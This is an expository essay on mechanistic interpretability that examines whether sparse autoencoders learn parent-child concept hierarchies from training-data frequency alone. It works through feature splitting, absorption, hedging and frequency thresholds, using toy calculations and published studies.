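# Whether sparse autoencoders learn concept hierarchies from training-data frequency alone

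## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would count as a hierarchy in one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few parts chosen from a long list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do, use SAEs mainly on language models, where the parts often match things a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or strings of DNA letters. Some parts are special cases of others. For example, one part may respond to mathematical prose and another to abstract algebra. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard training imposes no hierarchy on the parts. One simple explanation is frequency. Perhaps an SAE learns a general part and more specific ones only because general topics like mathematics appear in text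 more often than specific ones like abstract algebra. Testing this explanation requires a precise account of what an SAE does and a definition of "hierarchy", which researchers use in at least three different senses.

### Why researchers decompose activations

When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Interpreting these numbers, or neurons, one at a time often fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

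A likely cause is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a readout along one direction also picks up every overlapping concept that is present. Interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once. An SAE relies on the same sparsity to recover a short list of directions from the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really built from such directions.

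### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one non-negative number for each of the SAE's units. These units are the latents. Many papers call them "features", but Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", since whether a unit matches anything in the studied model is the very thing the method has to establish. For latent i the encoder computes

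f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

where w_i is a list of learned weights, b_i is a learned constant and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A latent fires, or is active, when its number is above zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's number by that latent's own direction d_i, a vector of length 1, and adds the results to a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f_1(x)·d_1 + f_2(x)·d_2 + … + f_m(x)·d_m

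Researchers choose the number of latents, m, which is called the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. In the largest, roughly 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. The average number of latents active on an input, called the SAE's L0, stayed under 300 in all three.

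Training adjusts the weights to lower the following quantity, averaged over all the training inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_m(x))

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. The L1 penalty falls whenever latents fire more weakly, even if the same ones fire, so it biases their strengths downward. Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and penalise L0. TopK SAEs keep the k strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, while BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average count over a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

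An example from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a submission to the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference, shows what the two terms do. In it, a model represents three colours and three shapes. The paper's example has no numbers, so suppose that "blue" adds 3 units along one axis and "square" adds 4 units along a perpendicular axis. A blue square then gives the activation vector (3, 4).

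- An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can rebuild the vector exactly with "blue" at strength 3 and "square" at strength 4. The error is 0, two latents are active and their strengths add up to 7.
- An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, can use a single "blue square" latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5. The error is again 0, but now one latent is active and the sum is 5.

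With λ = 0.1, the six-latent SAE has a loss of 0.7 on this input and the nine-latent SAE has a loss of 0.5. If the penalty is instead 0.1 per active latent, the losses are 0.2 and 0.1. Under a TopK rule with k = 1, the six-latent SAE keeps "square" and drops "blue", which gives an error of 3² = 9, while the nine-latent SAE still has no error. So two different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations perfectly, but the sparsity term favours giving each combination its own latent once the dictionary has room for all nine. Frequency plays no role in this comparison, and the result is the same if all nine combinations are equally common.

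### Concepts, parents and children

A concept is a property of the input, which a latent may or may not represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a label for a set of things with something in common. A parent is a general concept, and a child is a special case that implies it. For example, "dog" is a parent of "corgi" because every corgi is a dog. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this relation using sets, where the inputs that contain the child concept are a subset of those that contain the parent.

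Real cases are looser. Grandien and colleagues count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", although one can be sure of seeing a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash. They also let a child have several parents, so the resulting diagram is a directed graph without loops rather than a tree. These are relations between concepts, and they hold regardless of what any SAE contains, just as corgis are dogs regardless. One has to measure whether the latents of a given SAE stand in a matching relation, and there are three common ways to do it.

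### Splitting, firing together and kinship of directions

The best-known observation is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues kept the L1 coefficient fixed and enlarged the dictionary step by step. With 512 latents, one latent fired on what seemed to be every token of text in base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three latents together fired on roughly the same tokens: one mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more base64 latents.

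The digit latent makes sense given how the tokeniser splits text. The tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the model can predict that the token after a lone digit will not begin with a digit. Consistent with this, the digit latent raises the odds of digits much less than the letter latent does. The finer latents therefore follow distinctions that matter for the model's predictions, and counting how often digits occur in base64 would not have revealed that.

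Splitting is a hierarchy only when one compares dictionaries. The 4,096-latent dictionary, for example, no longer has the general base64 latent. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that one might have expected "base64" and "ASCII in base64" to coexist. He argues that they don't because of the training objective, and that this is not evidence that the studied model lacks hierarchies. The pattern is also not a clean tree. Bricken and colleagues followed latents for technical prose from one dictionary to the next and found that they merged as well as split.

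A larger dictionary refines a smaller one and also adds information it missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, by adding single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated something the smaller SAE already had, often in a finer version. Which concepts an SAE learns is therefore a separate question from how finely it learns them, and the number of latents isn't enough to determine either.

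Another way to look for a hierarchy stays within one dictionary and asks whether parent and child latents fire together. The usual measure is activation coverage, the share of a child latent's firings on which the parent latent also fires:

coverage = (inputs on which both fire) / (inputs on which the child fires)

If a corgi latent fires on 1,000 inputs and a dog latent fires on 900 of those, the coverage of "corgi" by "dog" is 0.9. If the dog latent fires on 20,000 inputs in total, the coverage of "dog" by "corgi" is 900/20,000, or 0.045. This difference identifies "dog" as the parent and "corgi" as the child. Grandien and colleagues use the same ratio, defined as the probability that the parent is active given that the child is active, and also require that at least one child is often active when the parent is. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature absorption, which lowers coverage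 because a general latent doesn't fire on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

High coverage is necessary for a parent-child relation but not enough, and Cao and colleagues give convincing counterexamples. One of their latents fired on about 20% of test tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet most of the narrower latents they could interpret had perfect coverage under it. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent for political words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was an apparent child of this one, also with perfect coverage, because the time latent happened to fire very weakly on those words. Both examples come from their own tree-shaped SAE, though they report similar false pairs in other designs.

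Another use of "hierarchy" concerns the decoder directions d_i. Bricken and colleagues projected the directions from their three smallest dictionaries onto a plane and saw clusters, including one of base64 latents and one of latents for Arabic script. Related latents have small angles between their directions, and Bricken and colleagues suggest this is because related concepts call for similar predictions, and so for similar patterns of neuron activity. These angles show which latents belong to one family, but they don't show which latent is the parent, because the angle from "dog" to "corgi" equals the angle from "corgi" to "dog". Two siblings such as "corgi" and "poodle" may also lie just as close as a parent and child. Nor is there an absolute scale for closeness. To decide when two latents match, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* used a cosine similarity (1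 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) threshold of 0.7 in GPT-2 Small and 0.4 in Google's Gemma 2.

These measurements can disagree about the same SAE, so a claim that an SAE "has a hierarchy" means little unless we know which measurement it is based on. The 4,096-latent dictionary has split base64 latents with similar directions, but no general base64 latent that fires with them. The meaningless latent of Cao and colleagues fires along with nearly everything, but its direction is not very similar to those of its supposed children.

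### What "frequency" refers to

A concept's own frequency is the share of training inputs in which it is present. Its conditional frequency is the same share, counted only among inputs that contain some other concept. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists four cases for "animal" and "elephant": both present, an animal but no elephant, an elephant but no animal, and neither. The third has probability zero because every elephant is an animal, and this zero probability makes "animal" the parent and "elephant" the child.

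Suppose dogs appear in 2% of inputs and corgis in 0.1%. The conditional frequency of corgis given dogs is then 5%. If we add text about dogs of every breed until dogs appear in 50% of inputs and corgis in 2.5%, the conditional frequency stays at 5%. If we instead keep dogs at 2% and replace other breeds with corgis until corgis appear in 1% of inputs, the conditional frequency rises to 50%. Both changes make corgis more common, but an SAE may respond to them differently, so reporting only that corgis became more common doesn't show which change was tested.

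By definition, a parent is never rarer than its child, so general latents will tend to represent more frequent concepts wherever hierarchy comes from. Finding this pattern in an SAE is therefore not evidence for any particular theory of its origin. The definitions also imply that a concept's own frequency cannot identify its relatives. If "teapot" and "corgi" each appear in 0.1% of inputs, only their conditional frequencies with respect to "dog" show that "corgi" is its child and "teapot" is not.

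How often a latent fires also differs from how often its concept appears in the training data. Arabic text made up 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training tokens. Their main Arabic-script latent missed some of it, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired. Of the tokens on which the main latent did fire, 19% were not Arabic. These errors carry over into any estimate of a concept's frequency based on its latent's firing rate, and absorption makes them worse, particularly for parents.

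"Training data" can also refer to two different datasets. The studied model learns from one body of text, and the SAE learns from the activations that the model produces on another, usually much smaller one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, both datasets came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model read 100 billion tokens, and the SAE trained on 8 billion activation samples. Because the source was the same, this set-up cannot show which dataset shaped the latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text only, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of it. The SAE's data contained no pictures, so the link between word and image must have come from the studied model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

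The text used to test an SAE is a third body of data, and it can also change the answer. Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small that was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. His theory rules out any latent that fires only while another latent is active, and he found no violations among 14 million pairs on OpenWebText. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and the latents involved tended to look like parents and children. In code, a latent for indentation fired wherever a latent for nested indentation did, though the second latent had represented islands and beaches on ordinary web text. The SAE's weights were identical in both tests, so co-firing on unfamiliar text is weak evidence that the SAE learned a hierarchy.

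### The frequency-only account

The frequency-only account is the claim that any hierarchy among an SAE's latents results solely from how often concepts occur in its training data. The loss is an average over inputs, so a concept present in more inputs counts for more. An SAE with few latents therefore reduces the loss most by representing common concepts, which tend to be general. As the dictionary grows, it can also represent rarer and therefore more specific concepts, and the result looks like a hierarchy although nothing in the training specifies one.

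If the frequency-alone account used only each concept's own frequency, it could not distinguish "corgi" from "teapot", and so could not predict which latents should fire together. A fairer version also uses conditional frequencies. This version excludes any contribution from the sparsity term, the SAE's architecture or the way the studied model arranges its directions.

Ranking concepts by frequency leaves out their strength, which also affects the loss. Suppose a concept appears in a small share p of inputs and adds a vector of length a whenever it does. An SAE that doesn't represent the concept has an average squared error higher by roughly p·a². If one concept is ten times rarer than another but its vector is four times as long, omitting it adds about 1.6 times as much error (16/10). The model being studied determines these lengths. A ranking by frequency therefore matches a ranking by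 usefulness only where strengths are about equal.

Three predictions follow from the account:

1. An SAE learns frequent concepts first, both in the course of training and as its dictionary grows.
2. A change in the frequencies of concepts in the SAE's training data changes which concepts it learns and how finely it divides them.
3. With the data fixed, a change in the SAE's design does not change the hierarchy.

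The first two predictions are less risky than the third. Any method that minimises an average error will depend somewhat on frequency, so confirming them would show only that frequency matters, which few researchers would deny. The third tests whether hierarchies depend solely on frequency. If an SAE with a nested or tree-shaped dictionary finds parents and children that a standard SAE misses on the same text, frequency cannot be the only cause.

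Base64 is already some evidence against that third prediction, because one latent became three when only the dictionary size changed, while the type of data and the L1 coefficient stayed the same. Frequency could explain why a larger dictionary adds latents for rarer concepts, but it does not explain why the general base64 latent disappeared, since base64 text as a whole was still more common than any of its varieties. A fair test has to hold the text, the studied model, dictionary size and L0 fixed, and vary only the rule by which latents fire or the loss that trains them.

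## Does the training objective reward hierarchy?

The third prediction of the frequency-only account concerns the SAE's design, of which the loss is the most basic part. No term of the standard loss compares one latent with another. The squared error compares the input with the sum of all the latents' contributions, and the L1 penalty adds up the latents' activation strengths. Cao and colleagues also include an auxiliary term, but only to revive latents that never fire. Shuffling the latents, each with its encoder weights and direction, doesn't change the loss. The loss doesn't mark any latent as general, and it doesn't fall just because a dog latent fires wherever a corgi latent does.

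Latents do affect each other indirectly, since together they have to add up to x. If we multiply out the squared error for two active latents i and j, one of the terms is

2 · f_i(x) · f_j(x) · (d_i · d_j)

This term is positive when both latents fire and the angle between their directions is small, as one would expect of a parent and child. So, other things being equal, firing together raises the loss. Swapping i and j leaves the term unchanged, so it can't favour either the parent or the child. The remaining term, the sparsity term, disfavours parents.

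### A parent latent with a hole in it

Suppose a parent concept adds a direction p to 10% of inputs. A child concept adds a second direction c to 3% of inputs, all of which also contain p. Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular. An input then contains p alone (7%), p + c (3%) or neither (90%).

The tidy solution has one latent for the parent direction p and one for the child direction c. In another solution, the child latent's decoder direction is parallel to p + c, and the parent latent is inactive whenever the child concept is present. Decoder directions have length 1 and p + c has length √2, so this child latent needs an activation of about 1.414.

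| Dictionary | Active on p (7%) | Active on p + c (3%) | Error | L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for p and c | parent at 1 | parent at 1, child at 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Child latent along p + c | parent at 1 | child at 1.414 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.112 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, but the second is sparser by either measure. The second is an example of feature absorption. Its dog latent would fire on poodles and terriers but not on corgis, and its coverage of the corgi latent would be zero.

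The second solution might seem to need an encoder that can compute "p but not c". An ordinary linear encoder with a ReLU is enough:

parent latent: ReLU((p − c) · x), which is 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c

child latent: ReLU(√2 · c · x), which is 0 on p and 1.414 on p + c

The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, so someone who looked only at the decoder would miss the parent's flaw, which is in the encoder.

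Training can also reach absorption gradually. A proof in *A is for Absorption* uses a number δ that runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's encoder is p − δc and the child latent's direction is c + δp. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, and the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises. The proof doesn't rescale the child's direction to length 1, but the penalty still falls with rescaling. On an input that contains the child, the summed strength of the latents is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.618 at δ = 0.5 and 1.414 at δ = 1. So every step towards absorption within this family of solutions lowers the loss, although the proof doesn't rule out a better solution outside it.

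The L0 saving equals the child's frequency, 0.03, because one fewer latent is active on exactly those inputs that contain the child. The parent's frequency does not affect it. If the parent were present in 50% of inputs, L0 would fall from 0.53 to 0.50, which is the same saving. This fits poorly with the frequency-only account, on which general latents exist because general concepts are common. L0 falls by just as much when the latent for a common parent stops firing on the child's inputs, and it falls by more if the child is more common.

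### A parent that always comes with a child

In the example above, the parent latent survives because 7% of inputs contain the parent alone. Now suppose the parent is still present in 10% of inputs, but always with one of five children. Each child appears in 2% of inputs and has its own perpendicular direction. Dogs are similar, since every dog belongs to some breed or mixture of breeds, whether or not the text names it.

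With six latents, one for the parent and one for each child, every input in the family activates two latents. L0 and the average L1 are both 0.20. With five latents, each pointing along the parent plus one child, every such input activates one latent. L0 is 0.10, the average L1 is about 0.141, and the error is still zero. The best sparse dictionary therefore has no parent latent, even though the parent is five times as common as any of its children and would rank first by frequency.

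This may explain the base64 result, where the general latent disappeared as the dictionary grew. Once each variety of base64 has a latent that includes the shared direction, a general latent only adds to the penalty.

The example assumes that the parent and child always have the same relative strength. If the strengths vary independently, five latents with fixed mixtures can't rebuild every input exactly, and a separate parent latent becomes useful again.

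### Absorption in trained SAEs

These calculations show which solution has the lower loss, but training might not find it. *A is for Absorption* used a toy model with activations built from four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, one for each concept. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty trained on 100 million of these activations. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. In a second version, the only change was that one of the 5% concepts occurred only when the 25% concept did. The rarer concept's latent then took on a mixture of both directions, and the common concept's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present.

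Each concept's own frequency was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. Conditional frequency can, and the fairer version of the frequency-only account includes it. But conditional frequency has this effect only because the loss penalizes activity.

Absorption was less complete under looser conditions. When the parent's strength varied a little from input to input, the parent latent still fired alongside the child, but only at about 0.22 when both concepts had a strength of 1. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67. Absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. TopK-type rules limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing each one, so leaving one latent inactive makes room for another.

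To look for absorption in real SAEs, the researchers chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the letter from the activation vector. The probes showed that the vectors contain this information. The researchers then compared the probes with the best-matching latents in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public Google DeepMind collection, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE did as well as the probes.

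One latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are right with the share of true cases it catches, was 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a second latent, which responds to variants of that word, did. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting the second latent to zero damaged the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So the child latent, "short", contained the direction of its parent, "starts with S", and the model was using that direction.

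To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but all of a letter's main latents missed. A miss counted as absorption if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. This is probably an undercount, because it excludes cases where the main latents fire weakly or several latents absorb the letter together. The method also fails after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with a lower L0.

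In the larger dictionaries, general latents missed more of the cases they should cover. If frequency alone produced these latents, a larger dictionary should have kept the ones a small dictionary has and added rarer ones. The first-letter task is also close to the five-children example, because a word can't start with S without being some particular word. A "starts with S" latent can survive there because even 65,000 latents are too few for every S-word to have its own. On this reading, which fits the data but which the researchers didn't test directly, the latent covers the S-words that don't have their own latents, and it covers fewer words as more of them get one.

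There is also evidence that training can miss the lower-loss solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known concepts in a 64-dimensional space, some of them in parent-child pairs. None of the SAEs recovered the full set of concepts, and none had a latent that met his criterion for merging two of them. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but 12 to 28 times as many latents were active as the data required, and most concepts had no closely matching latent. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recoveries or merges.

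This is a useful warning against inferring what a trained SAE has learned from the minimum of its loss. It is weaker evidence about hierarchy, because the SAEs failed just as badly when no concept had a parent. Something else about the set-up was too hard for them. On average, four to eight concepts were active at once, depending on how many were children, which is denser than in many toy models. As Plascencia points out, turning a concept into a child also made it much rarer, from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024. By the calculation above, absorbing such a child would reduce L0 by only about 0.001.

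### Combinations of unrelated concepts

The sparsity term can also merge concepts that are not parent and child, as the "blue square" latent showed earlier. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained SAEs on a tiny network with two sets of two concepts, analogous to two colours and two shapes. Each input had one concept from each set, and all four pairs were equally common. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs, even though each single concept was present in half of the inputs and each pair in only a quarter.

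Much of this result doesn't hold up, for reasons given in the discussion under the post. In the first dataset, the colour and the shape always had equal strength, so the activations lay along only four directions, one for each colour-shape pair. A commenter argued that the pairs were therefore the true concepts, and Anders agreed that in this dataset the SAE "isn't really learning" composed features. The commenter made a similar objection to a second dataset, in which the strengths were independent. The activations there fill a square, and its principal directions are the diagonals, which again correspond to pairs.

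A third dataset, in which 75% of the inputs contained a single concept, is more informative. The probabilities in the post imply that each concept was present in about 31% of inputs and each pair in about 6%, a ratio of five to one. More SAEs learned the single concepts than before, but some still learned pairs, and no choice of learning rate or penalty reliably prevented this. The researchers also tried adding a loss term that penalizes overlap between the latents' directions, which does compare latents with each other. It didn't help, because the four pair directions overlap no more than the four true ones.

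Two sets of two concepts are a special case, though, because they produce as many pairs as concepts. Two sets of ten produce 20 concepts and 100 pairs, and each pair is ten times rarer than each concept. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the single concepts once the sets are large enough, but they had not tested this. If they are right, SAEs learn general concepts because the number of latents is limited.

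### What happens when latents are scarce

The natural objection to the argument so far is that real dictionaries are too small to give every child concept its own latent. An SAE with room for only one of the two will do better on the training objective with a latent for "dog" than with one for "corgi".

In the first example, with p in 10% of inputs and c in 3%, suppose the SAE has only one latent. If it points along p, the average squared error is 0.03, because the child's part is missing from 3% of inputs. A latent along p + 0.37c lowers the error to about 0.019. It reconstructs a little of the child when the parent is alone and too little of it when the child is present, but squared error penalizes these two smaller errors less than one large one. The best single latent is therefore general, but it includes part of the child's direction as well as the parent's.

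Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) call this effect hedging. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two concepts, with the parent in 25% of inputs and the child in a fifth of those. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent was mostly parent, with a child component about a quarter as large. Raising the L1 penalty made no difference, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. Hedging also occurred without a hierarchy. When the two concepts were merely correlated, the latent still mixed them if the penalty was low. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second concept.

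To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. For comparison, they trained the original SAE for just as long without the new latents. If the old latents had contained pieces of the concepts that the new latents picked up, the old latents' directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. This happened in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more strongly at 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent fired on the code that loads style sheets into a web page. The old latent that changed the most was for "rel", the HTML attribute used to mark a link as a style sheet or as one of several other types.

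A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging. The sparsity term causes absorption, in which the parent latent fails to fire on some inputs where the child concept is present. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and mixes part of the child feature into the parent latent. Both effects were still present at around 65,000 latents. Some newer designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs, try to use one effect to offset the other.

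### When the general latent wins

With no latents for the family with five children, the average squared error is 0.20. The best single latent points along the parent plus a fifth of each child's direction, and it reduces the error to 0.08. A latent for one child, pointing along the parent plus that child, reduces it only to 0.12. After the best single latent, each further latent, up to the fifth, reduces the error by another 0.02.

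The first latent therefore removes six times as much error as any later one. Suppose an unrelated concept of length 1 is present in 5% of inputs. Giving it a latent removes 0.05 of error, so it ranks between the family's first and second latents. A small dictionary will take one general latent from each such family before it refines any of them. This is roughly what the frequency-only account predicts, so the reply is right about small dictionaries.

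It doesn't give us a hierarchy, though. With two latents for the family, the squared error is 0.06 whether they split the five children one and four or two and three. The latents cover different children in both cases, so neither fires everywhere the other does. The general latent covers fewer children with each added latent, and it is gone once there are five. A sixth latent for the parent would not reduce the error and would add 0.10 to L0. Frequency can therefore explain why a general latent appears in a small dictionary, but not why a parent and its children would appear together in a large one.

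So far each input has contained at most one child. If several children are present at once, sparsity can favour the parent instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when. Suppose k children are present, each adding a shared direction of length 1 and a direction of its own of length α. Using k child latents gives no error and costs λk under an L0 penalty. Using only a parent latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when

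λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With three children and α = 0.5, this means a λ of at least 0.375. With one child there is no such λ, since a single child latent is as sparse as the parent and more accurate. (Zhang and colleagues call it "absorption" when the parent replaces its children, which is the reverse of the usual meaning.)

The formula compares only these two dictionaries, not mixtures of them. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, the SAEs switched from children to parent within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what was distinctive about each child. This mixture is much closer to a real hierarchy, and a standard SAE design produced it. Whether it happens in language models probably depends on how often one token's activation vector contains several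 siblings. A passage that lists apples, bananas and pears may well produce such vectors. The family of words that start with S is less likely to, because each word is only one member of the family.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that an SAE with a suitable sparsity setting learns the most common concepts first, and that a large enough one recovers parents and children together. Parents that disappear at intermediate sizes should return at larger ones. They tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and biological species), the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some parents did disappear and then return.

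This seems to contradict the argument from sparsity because the two treat sparsity differently. An L1 or L0 penalty penalises every active latent. Peng and colleagues instead cap the number of active latents, and their proofs assume that the cap matches the number of concepts an input can contain. Under such a cap there is room for the parent latent, so using it adds no penalty and only the squared error matters. Suppose the parent's strength is 0.5 on some input and the child's is 1. Separate latents for p and c reconstruct 0.5p + c exactly. An absorbed pair can't, because the child latent adds too much of p and the parent latent can't fire at a negative strength to remove it. Its squared error is at least 0.125. So with a generous cap and strengths that vary independently, a separate parent latent gives better reconstruction. With a tight cap, absorption frees a place for another concept,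 and the holes in the parent latent's firing return.

The results on dictionary size are harder to reconcile. Absorption got worse with size in the first-letter study, but Peng and colleagues found that prefixes, a very similar kind of concept, were easiest to recover at the largest sizes. The two studies used different models, measures, and ways of choosing the sparsity. In their theory, Peng and colleagues count a concept as recovered if some latent's F1 score passes a threshold, and a parent latent can pass even if it fails to fire on a few examples of its concept. The "starts with S" latent scored 0.81 while missing "short" altogether.

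## Does a concept's frequency decide whether the autoencoder learns it?

When latents are scarce, the training objective favours general concepts because they are common. If frequency alone decides which concepts SAEs learn, then in SAEs trained on real language models, common concepts should get latents first and rarer ones should follow as the dictionary grows. The best-known evidence for this is the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues searched three dictionaries for latents representing several hundred concepts.

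### The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

There were too many latents, 34 million, to search by hand for one that represents a given concept. Templeton and colleagues therefore gave Sonnet a phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each of these latents responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-century physicists that said "especially Richard Feynman" was just specific enough to count, but giving Feynman only as an example was not.

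The test therefore checks whether a concept has its own latent. A concept without one can still be reconstructed from a combination of broader latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had many gaps. Only about 60% of London's boroughs had a latent, although Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The missing borough latents therefore can't be due to a lack of information in the model.

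To test whether frequency explains such gaps, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with a one-word name and few other meanings, then counted how often the name appeared with a space on either side in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The count is rough because it includes the verb "lead" among mentions of the metal and misses any mention followed by a comma.

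In all four categories, common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones nearly never did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was similar across categories, and it fell as the dictionary grew. It was always slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever fire. For the three dictionaries, N was roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million. After rescaling by N, the three curves nearly coincide:

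chance that a concept has its own latent ≈ S(log(p · N))

where p is the concept's frequency per token and S is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% a little below p · N = 1. For a word that appears once in 10 million tokens, p · N is about 0.1 in the smallest dictionary, 0.27 in the middle one and 1.2 in the largest, so only the largest is more likely than not to have a latent for it. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents.

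This is good evidence for the first prediction of the frequency-only account, but it has two limits. First, Sonnet's training data closely resembled the SAEs' data, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. Sonnet may represent such concepts weakly, and Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell which dataset is responsible. Second, the comparison is almost entirely between sibling concepts, such as iron and rhodium, which are both elements, with neither a special case of the other. The curve shows how likely "rhodium" is to have a latent, but not whether a latent for "metal" fires along with it.

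### Sharing out latents by frequency

The pattern has a simple theoretical explanation. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. An SAE has N latents to divide among concepts. Concept i is present in a share p_i of inputs and receives n_i latents, which leave a loss of L_i(n_i) on each input that contains it. Training then minimises

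p_1·L_1(n_1) + p_2·L_2(n_2) + p_3·L_3(n_3) + … , where n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + … = N

The loss splits into separate terms like this only under the strong assumptions that each latent represents a single concept and that different concepts have perpendicular directions.

In the simplest case, every concept is either absent or present at strength 1. A present concept with no latent adds 1 to the loss, all of it reconstruction error. With one latent, it adds only the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't help. Giving concept i a latent therefore lowers the expected loss by p_i·(1 − λ), where p_i is the concept's frequency. Since 1 − λ is the same for every concept, the best dictionary of N latents gives one each to the N most frequent concepts.

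To find how the loss changes with N, Michaud and colleagues assume that concept frequency falls with rank as a power law, p_i ∝ i^−(1+α). Concepts beyond rank N then contribute a loss proportional to N^−α, which is the part of the total loss that more latents could remove.

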